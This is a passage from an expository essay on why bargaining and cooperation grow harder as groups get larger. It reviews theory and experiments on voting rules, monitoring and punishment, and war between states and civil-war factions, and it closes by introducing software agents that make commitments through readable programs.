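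Norman proved that a fixed fee of this kind is close to the best possible arrangement in a large group. But it excludes parties that value access at less than the fee, although admitting them would cost nothing, and sometimes no fee can raise enough to fund the project. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average would still be 5, but no fee could raise more than 2.5 units per party, so a project that costs 3 units per party would fail. A fee also can't fund a stable climate, because no one can exclude parties that don't pay.

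Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem also requires that one party's value carry no information about another's. Suppose instead that each of two parties either gains or gains nothing, and thinks the other is in the same position with probability 2/3. The group can then require anyone who claims to gain nothing to accept a bet, receiving 1 unit if the other party makes the same claim and paying 2 if the other reports a gain. A party that gains nothing breaks even on average. A party that lies about its gain expects to lose 1 unit, because it believes the other probably gains too. The group can make this expected loss as large as it likes by raising the stakes.

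Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea in the 1980s, and it would make private information almost irrelevant. It requires parties who can afford large bets, do not mind the risk and do not collude. Neeman adds that it must be possible to infer a party's own value from its beliefs about the others. If some parties gain nothing but expect others to gain, they hold the same beliefs as the gainers, and no bet can be designed to separate the two. He proved that the probability of a yes then goes to zero again as the group grows, but his bound on it halves only when the group becomes about 4,000 times larger.

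Lehrer and Neeman reach a similar conclusion when each party's value is related only to its neighbours' values. They assume that the procedure treats everybody alike, on the grounds that tracking how each person's value relates to everyone else's would be too complicated in a large group. This assumption is reasonable for a town meeting, but perhaps less so for parties who can process much more information.

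### Bargaining in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested the effect of group size with 101 students at Oxford. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50 under Baron and Ferejohn's rules. The money halved after each failed round. In theory, every first proposal should have passed.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 7 |
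|---|---|---|
| First proposals that passed, majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| First proposals that passed, unanimity | 74% | 67% |
| Yes votes from non-proposers, unanimity | 84% | 91% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules, and unanimity led to more failures than majority rule at both sizes. The gap between the two rules was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven, which does not support Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that unanimity would also increase failures more in larger groups.

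The last row of the table helps to explain why. If each member of the larger groups had independently accepted only 84% of proposals, about 35% would have passed unanimously instead of 67%. In groups of seven, people were more willing to accept a less-than-equal share under unanimity than under majority rule, although Miller and Vanberg had expected people to act tougher when they had a veto and when the group was large. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, an earlier experiment with groups of three, the two economists had found that individuals rejected offers more often under unanimity.

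Proposers also asked for far less than the theory predicts. In all four conditions, the theory implies that they keep more than half of the money. Under unanimity, the average proposer asked for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven, or about 18% of the total in the larger groups. Most of these proposals were close to an equal split.

Miller and Vanberg ran only two sessions for each combination of group size and voting rule. Once they allowed for differences between sessions, the effect of group size remained clear, but the effect of unanimity was only weakly significant. The participants knew exactly how much money there was and had no way to commit to a demand in advance, so the experiment is evidence that larger groups disagree more even without the causes that the two theorems describe. It does not test either theorem, and its largest groups had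 only seven people.

### What majority rule costs

Majority rule is faster because proposers can ignore some members. In the groups of seven, 45% of proposals under majority rule gave money to exactly four members and nothing to the other three, and such proposals were twice as common in the last period as in the first. Miller and Vanberg mention other experiments in which proposers gained more power when participants could talk to one another.

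A majority can also make the group poorer. If 51 parties each gain 1 unit from a proposal and the other 49 each lose 3, it passes by simple majority and the group loses 96 units overall. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that their case against unanimity leaves this out, because every agreement in their model is efficient.

Majorities may also settle too early. Suppose three parties can divide 70 units today or 100 next year, with δ = 0.9. Waiting is worth 30 to each, or 90 in total, so they should wait. Under unanimity they do, since 70 units cannot give everyone 30. Under majority rule, the proposer can give one party 30, keep 40, and leave the third with nothing. This problem gets worse as the number of parties grows. Three parties will settle today for anything above 60 units, but 101 parties will settle for anything above about 45, because the proposer needs the votes of only about half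 of them. With a two-thirds rule, the threshold stays near 60. The economists Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo showed in 2002 that majority rule can lead to such hasty deals when the surplus varies over time, and Miettinen and Vanberg cite a 2020 experiment that supports the theory.

Unanimity can also get a group better terms from an outsider. In Bond and Eraslan (2006), *Bargaining collectively*, a firm offers its creditors a share of its future cash flow, and if they refuse, they can liquidate the firm for $100. The cash flow will be either $100 or $200, and each creditor has some private evidence about which. A large group that votes by majority pools this evidence well, so the firm offers half. The creditors accept only when the cash flow is $200, and they end up with $100 either way. Under unanimity, they would sometimes mistakenly reject half when the cash flow is $200, so the firm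 has to offer more.

If the cash flow is $150 or $200, the advantage reverses. Under majority rule, the firm prefers to offer two thirds, which the creditors always accept. Under unanimity, the creditors err by accepting too readily, so the firm can offer less. These results are for very large groups, but simulations suggest that they hold approximately with as few as ten creditors.

One of the two main replies from defenders of majority rule is that the winners can compensate the minority. This works when others can observe the losses, as with a dam that floods a known number of farms. When only the losers know their losses, compensation again encourages the exaggerated claims that Lehrer and Neeman describe. A group can avoid those claims by paying everyone the same amount, but then it will pay some losers too little.

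The other response is to require a larger majority, which also makes the cycles described earlier less likely. The European Union already decides many matters with 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Few governments want to extend this rule to foreign policy and taxation. In a 2020 survey of diplomatic sources, only six member states supported its wider use. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that an all-but-one rule might be easier to accept, because only one state at a time could be outvoted and, in their model, the rule removes the delay completely.

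A supermajority rule helps when a party would gain from the deal but is holding out for more. It does not help in the example where each of 100 parties values a project at 10 or 0, and those who refuse would gain nothing from it. If the group could charge everyone 3 units and go ahead whenever 30 parties voted yes, it would approve the project exactly when it was worthwhile, but the parties that gain nothing would have to pay too. A two-thirds rule would protect those parties better, but it would also block the project more than 99% of the time.

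## Monitoring and punishment in large groups

A vote settles the terms, but the parties still have to keep them. Where no court can compel them, their main reason to comply is that they will need one another again. In the five-town example, B complied if its discount factor δ was above about 0.65. Whether this threshold rises or falls with the number of parties depends on how much a party can gain by cheating and how much it could lose.

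### How patient the parties must be

Suppose n parties equally share a prize worth 1 unit every year, and any party could seize the whole prize once, after which cooperation ends and everyone gets nothing. A party that complies gets 1/n a year, which has a present value of (1/n)/(1 − δ), where δ is the yearly discount factor. Seizing the prize yields 1, so a party does at least as well by complying only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Firms that have agreed to keep prices high face this problem if any one firm can take the whole market for a while by undercutting the rest.

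The calculation is different for a non-rival good. Suppose each party can contribute 1 unit a year, and each contribution returns r units to every party, including the contributor. If r is below 1, no party gains from its own contribution, but if rn is above 1, everyone is better off when all contribute. A party that skips a year saves 1 unit and loses r, a gain of 1 − r. If the others then stop contributing for good, the party loses rn − 1 in every later year. Complying is worthwhile if δ is at least (1 − r)/((n − 1)r).

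| Smallest δ that sustains cooperation | 2 parties | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any party can seize the whole prize | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Each contribution returns 0.4 to every party | – | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Each contribution returns 2 in total, divided equally | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

With the prize, the temptation to cheat stays the same as the group grows, but the share a cheat gives up shrinks. With the non-rival good, the temptation is always 0.6 units, but a cheat loses the benefit of more contributions as the group grows. (Two parties have nothing to gain from cooperating at r = 0.4, because their two contributions return only 0.8 to each.) In the last row, the parties have to divide the benefit, so growth makes cooperation harder, but the threshold never exceeds one half. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also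 reject any general link between group size and the patience needed to cooperate, and cite standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less patience.

All these figures assume the harshest threat, grim trigger, under which everyone stops cooperating for good after a single breach. In the non-rival case with 100 parties, the other 99 would each give up 39 units a year to punish a gain of 0.6. The threat is credible in a narrow sense, since nobody gains by contributing alone once the others have stopped. But all of them would gain by agreeing to start again, and a cheat who expects that has little to fear. The figures also assume that the stakes stay the same from year to year, which may not be true if one party is becoming more powerful. Finally, they assume that everyone sees every breach.

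### What the parties can observe

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. With only two, each would see that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) quote this passage in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, and work out how much information a large group needs in order to cooperate.

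In their opening example, the parties see only one public signal in each period, which shows whether everybody cooperated. If nobody ever fails by accident, this signal is enough for a group of any size, because it reveals any breach. But suppose each party fails by accident 1% of the time. A deliberate breach then changes the signal only if nobody else has failed. The chance of that is 91% with ten parties, 37% with a hundred and 0.004% with a thousand. In a group of a thousand, the signal almost always shows a failure, so one more breach goes unnoticed.

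Sugaya and Wolitzky measure information by channel capacity, C, which is the most that the signal can reveal in one period about what each party did. A yes-or-no alarm carries at most one bit, however many parties it covers. A separate yes-or-no report on each of a thousand parties can carry up to a thousand bits. They prove that no equilibrium can ask the parties to resist, on average, a temptation larger than a constant times

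√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/n).

The constant depends on how often accidents happen and how much is at stake. If the information per party, C/n, is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ, the parties behave almost as if they would never meet again.

Suppose ten parties with a δ of 0.9 rely on a signal. If the group grows to a thousand, the limit on temptation stays the same only if δ rises to about 0.999 or the signal carries a hundred times as much information.

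A single shared measurement, such as a market price, a team's output or the water level in an aquifer, provides a limited amount of information, and that limit does not rise with the number of parties. Measurements of each party, such as a meter on every pump or the ratings that eBay and Airbnb collect on each user, add information as parties join. One gauge in the aquifer might be enough for the five towns, but it would not be enough for five hundred.

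The result assumes that accidents strike the parties independently. If a storm makes everyone fail at once, the argument no longer shows that size does harm. The limit also applies to the average party, so it matters little when only a few are tempted. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, one seller could cut quality, while thousands of buyers have no reason to cheat. A signal about the seller alone can sustain cooperation, however many buyers there are.

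They also prove a near-converse, using random audits. In each period, inspectors check every party with the same probability and publish what they find. The parties can then sustain almost any outcome that leaves all of them clearly better off than they would be without cooperation, if (1 − δ) × n × log n / C is close to zero. Cooperation is impossible when the same ratio without the factor log n is large. That factor is about 7 for a thousand parties and 14 for a million, so the gap between the two results is narrow.

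The factor comes from how compliance is rewarded in the proof. Each party builds up a score from audits of its conduct over a long block of periods, and that score affects what it gets in the next block. If a run of luck pushes any party's score outside the allowed range, the arrangement breaks down for everyone until the block ends. Such a run is more likely to happen to someone in a larger group, so keeping it rare requires more patience or more auditing.

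Audits can work even if they are infrequent. At δ = 0.9, town B would lose 144 units by being shut out of the plant, so a 21% chance of inspection each year is enough to stop it from opening its valve at night to gain 30. That percentage is the same for five towns and for five hundred, as long as the gain and the loss are the same for each of them. (The calculation ignores accidents. If valves sometimes leak, shutting a town out for good would be too harsh.)

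### Punishing one party or everyone

A group that detects a breach can punish only the offender, or it can punish everyone, as firms do when they answer a suspected price cut with a price war. Collective punishment hardly works in large groups, although it seems to need less information because nobody has to identify the offender.

Suppose a party that tries to comply still fails 10% of the time, while a deliberate breach always shows up as a failure. A breach gains 1 unit, and cooperation is worth 2 units to each party per period. If the number of failures reaches a set threshold, every party is penalized. The penalty must be large enough to deter a breach, but accidental failures will sometimes trigger it, and the average loss from these false alarms must not exceed the 2 units that cooperation is worth.

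| Number of parties | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest workable trigger (number of failures) | 1 | 14 | 149 |
| Penalty needed if everyone pays | 2.9 | 15 | 2.7 million |
| Penalty needed if only those who fail pay | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In a group of a thousand, accidents alone cause about 100 failures per period. If everyone were punished whenever failures reached about 100, punishment would occur about half the time. Raising the trigger to 149 makes false alarms rare enough, but then a single breach almost never sets off the punishment, so only an enormous penalty can deter it. The largest possible penalty is the loss of all cooperation, so δ would have to be above 0.999999. If only those who fail are fined, a breach raises a party's chance of being fined from 10% to 100% regardless of what the others do, so a small fine is enough.

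Sugaya and Wolitzky prove in general that if punishments always move everyone's payoffs together, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow roughly exponentially with the number of parties, even if everybody can see exactly who failed. A group that can make only a few checks should therefore use them to catch individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that nobody has yet tested this prediction systematically.

Some large groups sustain cooperation by monitoring their members and punishing individual offenders. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers, who account for over 90% of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales, and it can search the premises of those who break the rules, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually have their farms seized. The members do not seem to comply out of fear of a price war. The federation has government backing, so the agreement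 is only partly self-enforcing. The farmers, fishers and herders studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom are a better example of self-enforcement, because they managed shared resources without outside enforcement by watching one another and punishing individual offenders.

### Parties who never cooperate

Under the assumptions so far, every party complies when it benefits from complying. A large group probably contains a few that never comply, out of stubbornness, confusion or malice. In the early 1990s the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that anonymous strangers who meet in random pairs can cooperate under the threat of contagion. Anyone who meets a cheat starts to cheat everybody, so a breach eventually spreads back to hurt the party that began it. Ellison noted that a single "crazy" player who always cheated would ruin this arrangement.

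Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that every other arrangement also fails in large anonymous groups, no matter how patient the parties are or how well they observe one another's actions. In an anonymous group, a party's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so nobody can single out an offender. The proof also requires that nobody knows exactly how many bad apples (parties that always cheat) there are.

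If a normal party acts like a bad apple when there are 100 of them, there will seem to be 101. Since 101 was almost as likely as 100 to begin with, the others can hardly react. In equilibrium the party must not gain by doing this, so bad apples cannot do much better than normal parties. But whenever one party cheats and another cooperates, the one that cheats does better, so the normal parties must also cheat nearly all the time.

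The paper's formula shows how large a group must be for this to matter. Suppose two parties get 2 units each when both cooperate and 1 unit each when both cheat, and a party that cheats a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If each party has a 1% chance of being a bad apple, the normal parties cooperate at most about 16% of the time in a group of 10,000 and 1.6% in a group of a million. In a group of 100, the formula does not rule out any level of cooperation. If everyone knew there were exactly seven bad apples, the argument would fail at any group size, because a normal party that cheated would stand out as an eighth.

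Sugaya and Wolitzky use the same reasoning to extend Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem on yes-or-no projects to parties whose values are correlated. The extension requires a cap on payments, which rules out the large bets that Crémer and McLean use.

Identifying offenders helps only if the group can then hurt them more than it hurts itself. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, found that cooperation in a large population can survive bad apples only when the others can push a cheat's payoff below the population's average. Rewarding contributors to a public good does not achieve this. Other members fund the rewards, so the average does not rise, and a party that neither contributes nor pays still ends up above it. Involuntary fines on non-contributors work because they lower the offender's own payoff.

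When parties meet in random pairs and recognise each other, each pair can treat its dealings as a separate relationship, so a party that cheats damages only its own relationships. But in a group of n parties, two particular parties meet only once in every n − 1 periods on average, so losing one partner is a weak threat. With the payoffs above, cooperation needs a δ of at least 1 − 1/n, the same as for the prize that anyone can seize. If everyone can also see how each party has treated the others, and no party can return under a new name, all of them can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat from the next period on. The threshold then falls to one half for a group of any size.

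### Group size in the laboratory

Larger groups cooperate more in some experiments and less in others. In a 2016 study by Diederich and colleagues, 1,110 people played a public goods game in groups of 10, 40 and 100, and larger groups contributed more. In a 2015 study by Nosenzo and colleagues, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when each contribution brought every member a low return, and less when the return was high. But most such games end after a known number of rounds, so the thresholds above do not strictly apply to them. Changing the size of the group also tends to change the incentive to cheat.

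Martínez-Martínez and Normann removed this second problem in games with no known end. They put 142 participants into groups of two, three, four, six or nine. In the basic version of the game, each person earned points at a rate of 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These rates were the same for every group size, so the δ needed for cooperation was always 0.5. Participants could change their action at any moment, and each game lasted a minute on average but could stop at any time.

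Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in groups of two to 13% in groups of nine. These averages include two versions of the game with less favourable payoffs. Groups of four or more almost never reached full cooperation. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but the larger groups did not. When the gain from defecting was twice as large, group size had no statistically clear effect. In separate sessions, participants who could choose partial cooperation with a slider cooperated much less, although the slider might have let them build up trust gradually.

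Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the others cooperates 90% of the time, independently, a person with one partner gets full cooperation 90% of the time, while a person with eight partners gets it only 43% of the time. One way to account for this risk is to calculate how patient people must be to cooperate when they think each of the others is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the basic game, the required patience (δ) is 0.67 for two people, 0.89 for four and 0.996 for nine.

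This explains the direction of the result better than its size. The computer updated the game ten times a second, which corresponds to a δ of 0.998, so even groups of nine should have cooperated. But people cannot react that fast. If they need a second to respond, the effective δ is about 0.983, which is too low for groups of nine but high enough for groups of six, which also cooperated little. The participants could see what share of their group was cooperating but not who was defecting, so they could not punish individuals.

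*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of uncertainty more directly. The main experiment had 252 students in groups of two, four and ten. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 3/4, which serves as δ. Everyone earned $20 in a round when all cooperated and $11 when all defected. Cooperating cost either $9 or $1 compared with defecting, and it paid off only if everyone else in the group cooperated too. The required δ was 0.5 at the high cost and 0.1 at the low cost, whatever the group size.

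| | 2 people, $9 cost | 4 people, $9 cost | 4 people, $1 cost | 10 people, $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 50% | 3.5% | 79% | 36% |
| Cooperation in later rounds | 45% | 0.6% | 41% | 19% |

The table covers the last five of 20 games, when participants had experience. At either cost, the larger groups cooperated much less. A lower cost can make up for a larger group, since four people with a $1 cost kept cooperating about as often as two people with a $9 cost. The design is demanding, though, because one defector spoils the result for everyone. In 1,145 attempts at the high cost, only one group of four succeeded, for a single round.

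Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation rose immediately from 18% to 60%. When they grew from two to four, it fell gradually to 17%, so experience of cooperating in a small group helped only temporarily. In another version, only two of the four members had to cooperate for the group to succeed. People cooperated less than in ordinary pairs because each preferred to leave cooperating to the others.

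Talking helped far more than any of these changes. When groups of four with the $9 cost could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95% of participants cooperated in the first round and 80% in later rounds. But the benefit of talking disappeared when the chance of another round fell from 3/4 to 1/2, which is exactly the threshold for cooperation.

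## Armed rivals and shifting power

The threat of future punishment works only if the other parties will still be strong enough to carry it out. Armed parties can take what they want by force, and a victory can change who is able to punish whom. For armed parties, the disagreement point is usually the result they expect from war.

### Why two rivals should be able to settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, given that both sides suffer losses in war. Suppose two states can divide $100 if they agree. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

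If state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. A stronger state can demand more, but there are still shares that both states prefer to war. For example, if the prize is $100, war would cost each state $20, and A has a 70% chance of winning, any share for A between $50 and $90 would suit both.

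The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the states can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon doubts that truly indivisible issues are common, because states can add payments or link several issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states could reach an agreement even over an indivisible prize. They could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

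Fearon finds two better explanations for war between rational leaders. The first is that they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If both states are sure of winning the $100, each expects $80 from a war and will accept nothing less. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining how it meant to win would have made winning harder. A third state adds to the uncertainty, since one rival may know its intentions while the other does not.

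### Promises that a stronger party will not keep

Fearon's other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails, even though it would help everyone, because some party cannot credibly promise to keep it. Powell shows how a coming change in military strength creates this problem.

Suppose two states share an income of 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the remaining 80 to the winner. State 1 has a 30% chance of winning this year, but a 70% chance from next year on. If state 2 attacks now, it can expect 56 units a year. If it waits, state 1 could expect 56 from a war and will demand at least that much, which leaves state 2 with at most 44.

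A permanent split of 60 for state 2 and 40 for state 1 would be better for both than a war today, from which state 1 can expect only 24. But once state 1 is stronger, it will have no reason to accept 40. Even if state 1 gives up all 100 units in the first year, that does not make up for what state 2 loses later. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 496 to state 2 even with this concession, while attacking is worth 560.

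State 2 therefore attacks even though it does not expect state 1 to attack later. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If state 1's chance of winning rose from 30% to 70% in four yearly steps, state 2 could take all 100 units in each of the first four years. Waiting would then be worth 633 to state 2, so state 2 would keep the peace. Powell's condition for war between very patient states is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the probability of winning from one period to the next and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, a sudden change of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition.

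Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. When striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating lets its rival strike first, which shifts the odds just as economic growth or a technology race might. Conceding territory can also shift the odds if it includes a mountain pass or another strategic position.

Sometimes a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. This is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others gain some too. By contrast, Russia in 1914 could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once its army had grown. German leaders feared that growth, and Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

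Additional parties can make such shifts in power more sudden. If states A, B and C are equally strong, B has an even chance of winning a war against A alone, but only a one-in-three chance if A and C combine their forces. If war destroys 10% of the prize, an expected drop of about 11 percentage points is enough to make a preventive attack worthwhile. B's chance would drop by about 17 points, so B might attack A before the alliance forms. C could instead keep the peace by promising to support whichever state is losing strength, if the others believe the promise.

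A third party inside one of the states can have a similar effect. In another of Powell's models, the government of state 1 has a rival faction at home. Suppose the states are dividing 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and state 1 has a 70% chance of winning. If each state acted as a single party, both would accept any settlement that gave state 1 between 56 and 76 units.

Now suppose that whoever governs state 1 keeps 90% of its income and the other faction gets 10%. The present government has a 50% chance of staying in power in peacetime, but a 90% chance after a victory. War is worth about 46 units to it, while peace is worth half of whatever state 1 gets. It would therefore need a settlement that gives state 1 about 92 units, but state 2 will concede no more than 76. The government would accept less if its domestic rivals could guarantee it a larger share after it lost office,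 but nobody can enforce such a guarantee.

### How a third party can remove every settlement

The parties could avoid all of these wars if they could make binding agreements. But in *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) found that three parties may have no settlement that they all prefer to fighting, even if they know everything about one another and any agreement is perfectly enforceable.

In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state's loss equals the distance between the policy and its ideal point. A state can accept a proposed policy or attack either of the others. Its chance of winning a war is proportional to its strength, the winner sets the policy at its ideal point, and every state that fights suffers an additional loss. If two states go to war, the third can join, and then all three fight one another. A neutral mediator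 proposes a policy acceptable to all three whenever one exists, so that no state's tactics cause a war.

Suppose the three parties are equally strong, their ideal points are 0, 0.5 and 1, and each loses c by fighting. If party 1 attacks party 2 and party 3 stays out, the policy ends up at 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Party 1 expects to lose 0.25 + c, so it accepts policies only up to 0.25 + c. Party 3 can also attack party 2, so it accepts policies only from 0.75 − c. No policy satisfies both if c is below 0.25. At c = 0.1, for example, party 1 accepts nothing above 0.35 and party 3 nothing below 0.65.

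Without party 2, parties 1 and 3 would always reach a settlement. They could fight only each other, and a war would leave the policy at 0 or 1. Party 1 would accept any policy up to 0.5 + c, and party 3 any policy at 0.5 − c or above, so both would accept 0.5, however little harm a war would do.

The middle party removes the settlement even though it demands nothing, because both extremes would rather fight it than each other. Losing to a moderate harms them less than losing to the opposite extreme. Each pair of parties would accept policies close to the average result of a war between them, which is 0.25 for parties 1 and 2, 0.5 for parties 1 and 3, and 0.75 for parties 2 and 3. When war does little damage, no single policy is close enough to all three averages.

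More parties make the problem worse if outsiders always stay out. With equally strong parties spaced evenly from 0 to 1, each extreme party can attack an even closer neighbour. Five parties have no settlement if c is below 0.375, and eleven have none if it is below 0.45. But with eleven parties, one party seems unlikely to be able to defeat a single neighbour and then dictate policy to the other nine.

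### When outsiders join the war

Party 3 has a strong reason to join the fight. If parties 1 and 2 fight alone, the policy will end up at an average distance of 0.75 from party 3's ideal point. Joining reduces that distance to 0.5, so party 3 joins whenever c is below 0.25.

Party 1 then has to expect a three-way war, in which the policy would end up 0.5 away from its ideal on average, so it now accepts anything up to 0.5 + c. By the same reasoning, party 3 accepts anything from 0.5 − c upward, and everyone again accepts a policy of 0.5. Outsiders join at exactly the costs at which the settlement had disappeared, so the symmetrical example never ends in war.

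Deterrence fails in a less balanced example of Gallop's. Party 2, whose ideal point is 0.1, is three times as strong as each of the others, but its cost of fighting is 0.5, while theirs is 0.1. Party 3 would join a war between parties 1 and 2, which raises the highest policy party 1 will accept from 0.175 to 0.36. But party 3 can attack party 1 and will accept nothing below 0.4, so no policy satisfies both. Party 2 does not defend party 1 because its cost of fighting is too high. If that cost were also 0.1, party 2 would help, and any policy between about 0.23 and 0.36 would satisfy all three.

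Gallop uses the Taiwan Strait as an example of successful deterrence, where China tolerates moderate policies because it expects the United States to defend Taiwan. Syria could not similarly deter Israel from invading Lebanon in 1982, and it would not let the invasion go unanswered.

Gallop adds a bonus for allies, who fight together against the third party, and finds that it prevents war only if it is large enough. In the unbalanced example, an alliance between parties 2 and 3 would have to reduce party 1's chance of winning from 20% to below about 13% for party 1 to accept 0.4. Gallop also expects effective alliances to make the remaining wars larger.

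Adding a third party seldom leads to war in Gallop's model. Gallop simulated almost 6.9 million combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs, and about 1.1% led to war. This percentage is a poor guide to real disputes because it depends on which combinations Gallop tried. Wars were generally more common when ideal points were further apart, and less common when strengths were more unequal.

### What the winner can take

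A stronger objection is that the incentive to fight depends on what the model assumes a victory achieves. In the unbalanced example, party 1 is willing to attack an opponent three times as strong because even a defeat would set the policy at 0.1. The two could agree on a policy near 0.1 without fighting, but in the model only a military victory can impose it on party 3. They would have no need to fight each other if their agreement could bind party 3, and they would gain much less from fighting if a victory did not bind it either.

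The result also requires the dispute to be over a policy that affects everyone, such as whether Iran has a nuclear programme. Gallop reports that the result does not hold when three parties divide a good, because there is always some division that all three prefer to war.

Suppose each party's share is proportional to its strength, and parties that fight can win only each other's shares. If three equal parties divided 100 units, each would have 33.3, and two who fought would each have an even chance of ending up with 66.7. Neither would gain on average, and both would suffer losses from the war itself. The same argument works for any number of parties, and for parties of unequal strength.

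It fails if the winner of a two-party war can take everything, including the share of the party that stayed out. Each of three equal parties would then need 50 units minus its cost of war to keep the peace. If that cost is below 16.7, there are not enough units for all three. This resembles dividing money by majority vote, where any two of the three can take the whole sum. Gallop notes that the economist Debraj Ray concluded the opposite in 2009, that disputes over goods from which others can be excluded are more likely to lead to conflict. What a victor can seize may therefore matter more than whether the dispute is about a policy or a good.

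### Disputes between states

Gallop reports that about 2% of militarised disputes between two states escalated to war, compared with about 10% of those with three states and 15% of all those with more than two. These are raw percentages, not adjusted for how serious the disputes were.

States may also join a dispute because it is already turning into a war. If so, escalation would increase the number of parties, and the figures would look much the same even if extra parties did not make bargaining harder. The figures fit Gallop's theory, but also theories based on private information or holding out.

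### Civil wars

David Cunningham collected monthly data on the parties to civil wars since the Second World War and found, in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), that wars lasted longer when more parties could block a settlement. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012) defines these veto players as parties with their own preferences about the outcome, a cohesive organisation and enough military strength to continue the war alone.

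Cunningham expects wars with more veto players to last longer, for several reasons. Fewer agreements are acceptable to all of them, and their shifting alliances complicate the talks. Each knows less about the others' strength, and each may hold out to sign last on better terms. His book *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* covers more than 200 conflicts. One chapter, *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012), reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two.

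Part of this could be arithmetic, because a war continues until the last group stops fighting. If every rebel group has the same independent chance of fighting for thirteen years, a war between a government and three rebel groups is at most three times as likely to last that long as a war between a government and one, but the reported ratio is higher. Cunningham's analysis also suggests that each group fights for longer when other veto players are present, which the arithmetic does not explain.

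The comparison still does not prove that additional veto players prolong wars. A weak government or difficult terrain could make a war long and also allow more groups to form. Monthly data can separate groups that were already fighting from those that appeared later, but they cannot rule out a common cause. Rebels' strength and location may also affect how long a war lasts. In *It Takes Two* (2009), Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan argue that strong rebels tend to fight short wars and win concessions, while weak rebels can fight for years if they operate in remote areas.

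Peace talks can increase the number of parties. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) describe research suggesting that rebel groups often split into factions for and against a settlement, and an earlier study found more splits where there was international mediation. If mediators concentrate on the wars that are already hardest to end, that difficulty will be part of the reason those wars have more parties.

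In Findley and Rudloff's (2012) computational model, fragmentation did not always make wars longer, and wars with fragmented combatants often ended in negotiated agreements. A simulation cannot overturn the pattern in the historical data, but this one gives reason to doubt that every new faction makes peace harder.

Cunningham accepts that the statistics cannot show why wars with more veto players last longer. In *Bargaining and fighting in Rwanda and Burundi* (2012), he compares negotiations in Rwanda's war of 1990–94, which had two combatants, with those in Burundi's war of 1991–2008, which had several. The comparison can show how bargaining problems arose in these talks, but two countries are too few to isolate the effect of the number of combatants. Rwanda is also a poor example of a lasting two-party peace, because genocide began less than a year after the 1993 agreement.

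The aims of the additional parties seem to matter a great deal. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham, 2010) found that foreign states that intervened in civil wars since the Second World War with an independent agenda made those wars substantially longer, a much larger effect than that of interventions in general. Such states lose less from the fighting than the local parties do and have less to gain from a settlement. An outside state that shares one side's aims adds an army but may not add another set of demands to negotiate.

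## Commitments that software agents can make and verify

Powell's rising state could keep the peace if it could prove, while still weak, how it would behave once strong. Governments can rarely prove this, but a party that acts through software might do so by showing the others its code. It might also place assets in a smart contract, a program on a shared computer network that pays them out automatically when stated conditions hold. Either step could make an agreement binding without a court, though it might not remove the difficulties of having many parties.

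### Programs that read one another

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied parties who each submit a program to act for them, where every program can read the others' text before it acts. In the game from the bad-apples example, two parties get 2 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If they meet only once and cannot see each other's plans, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

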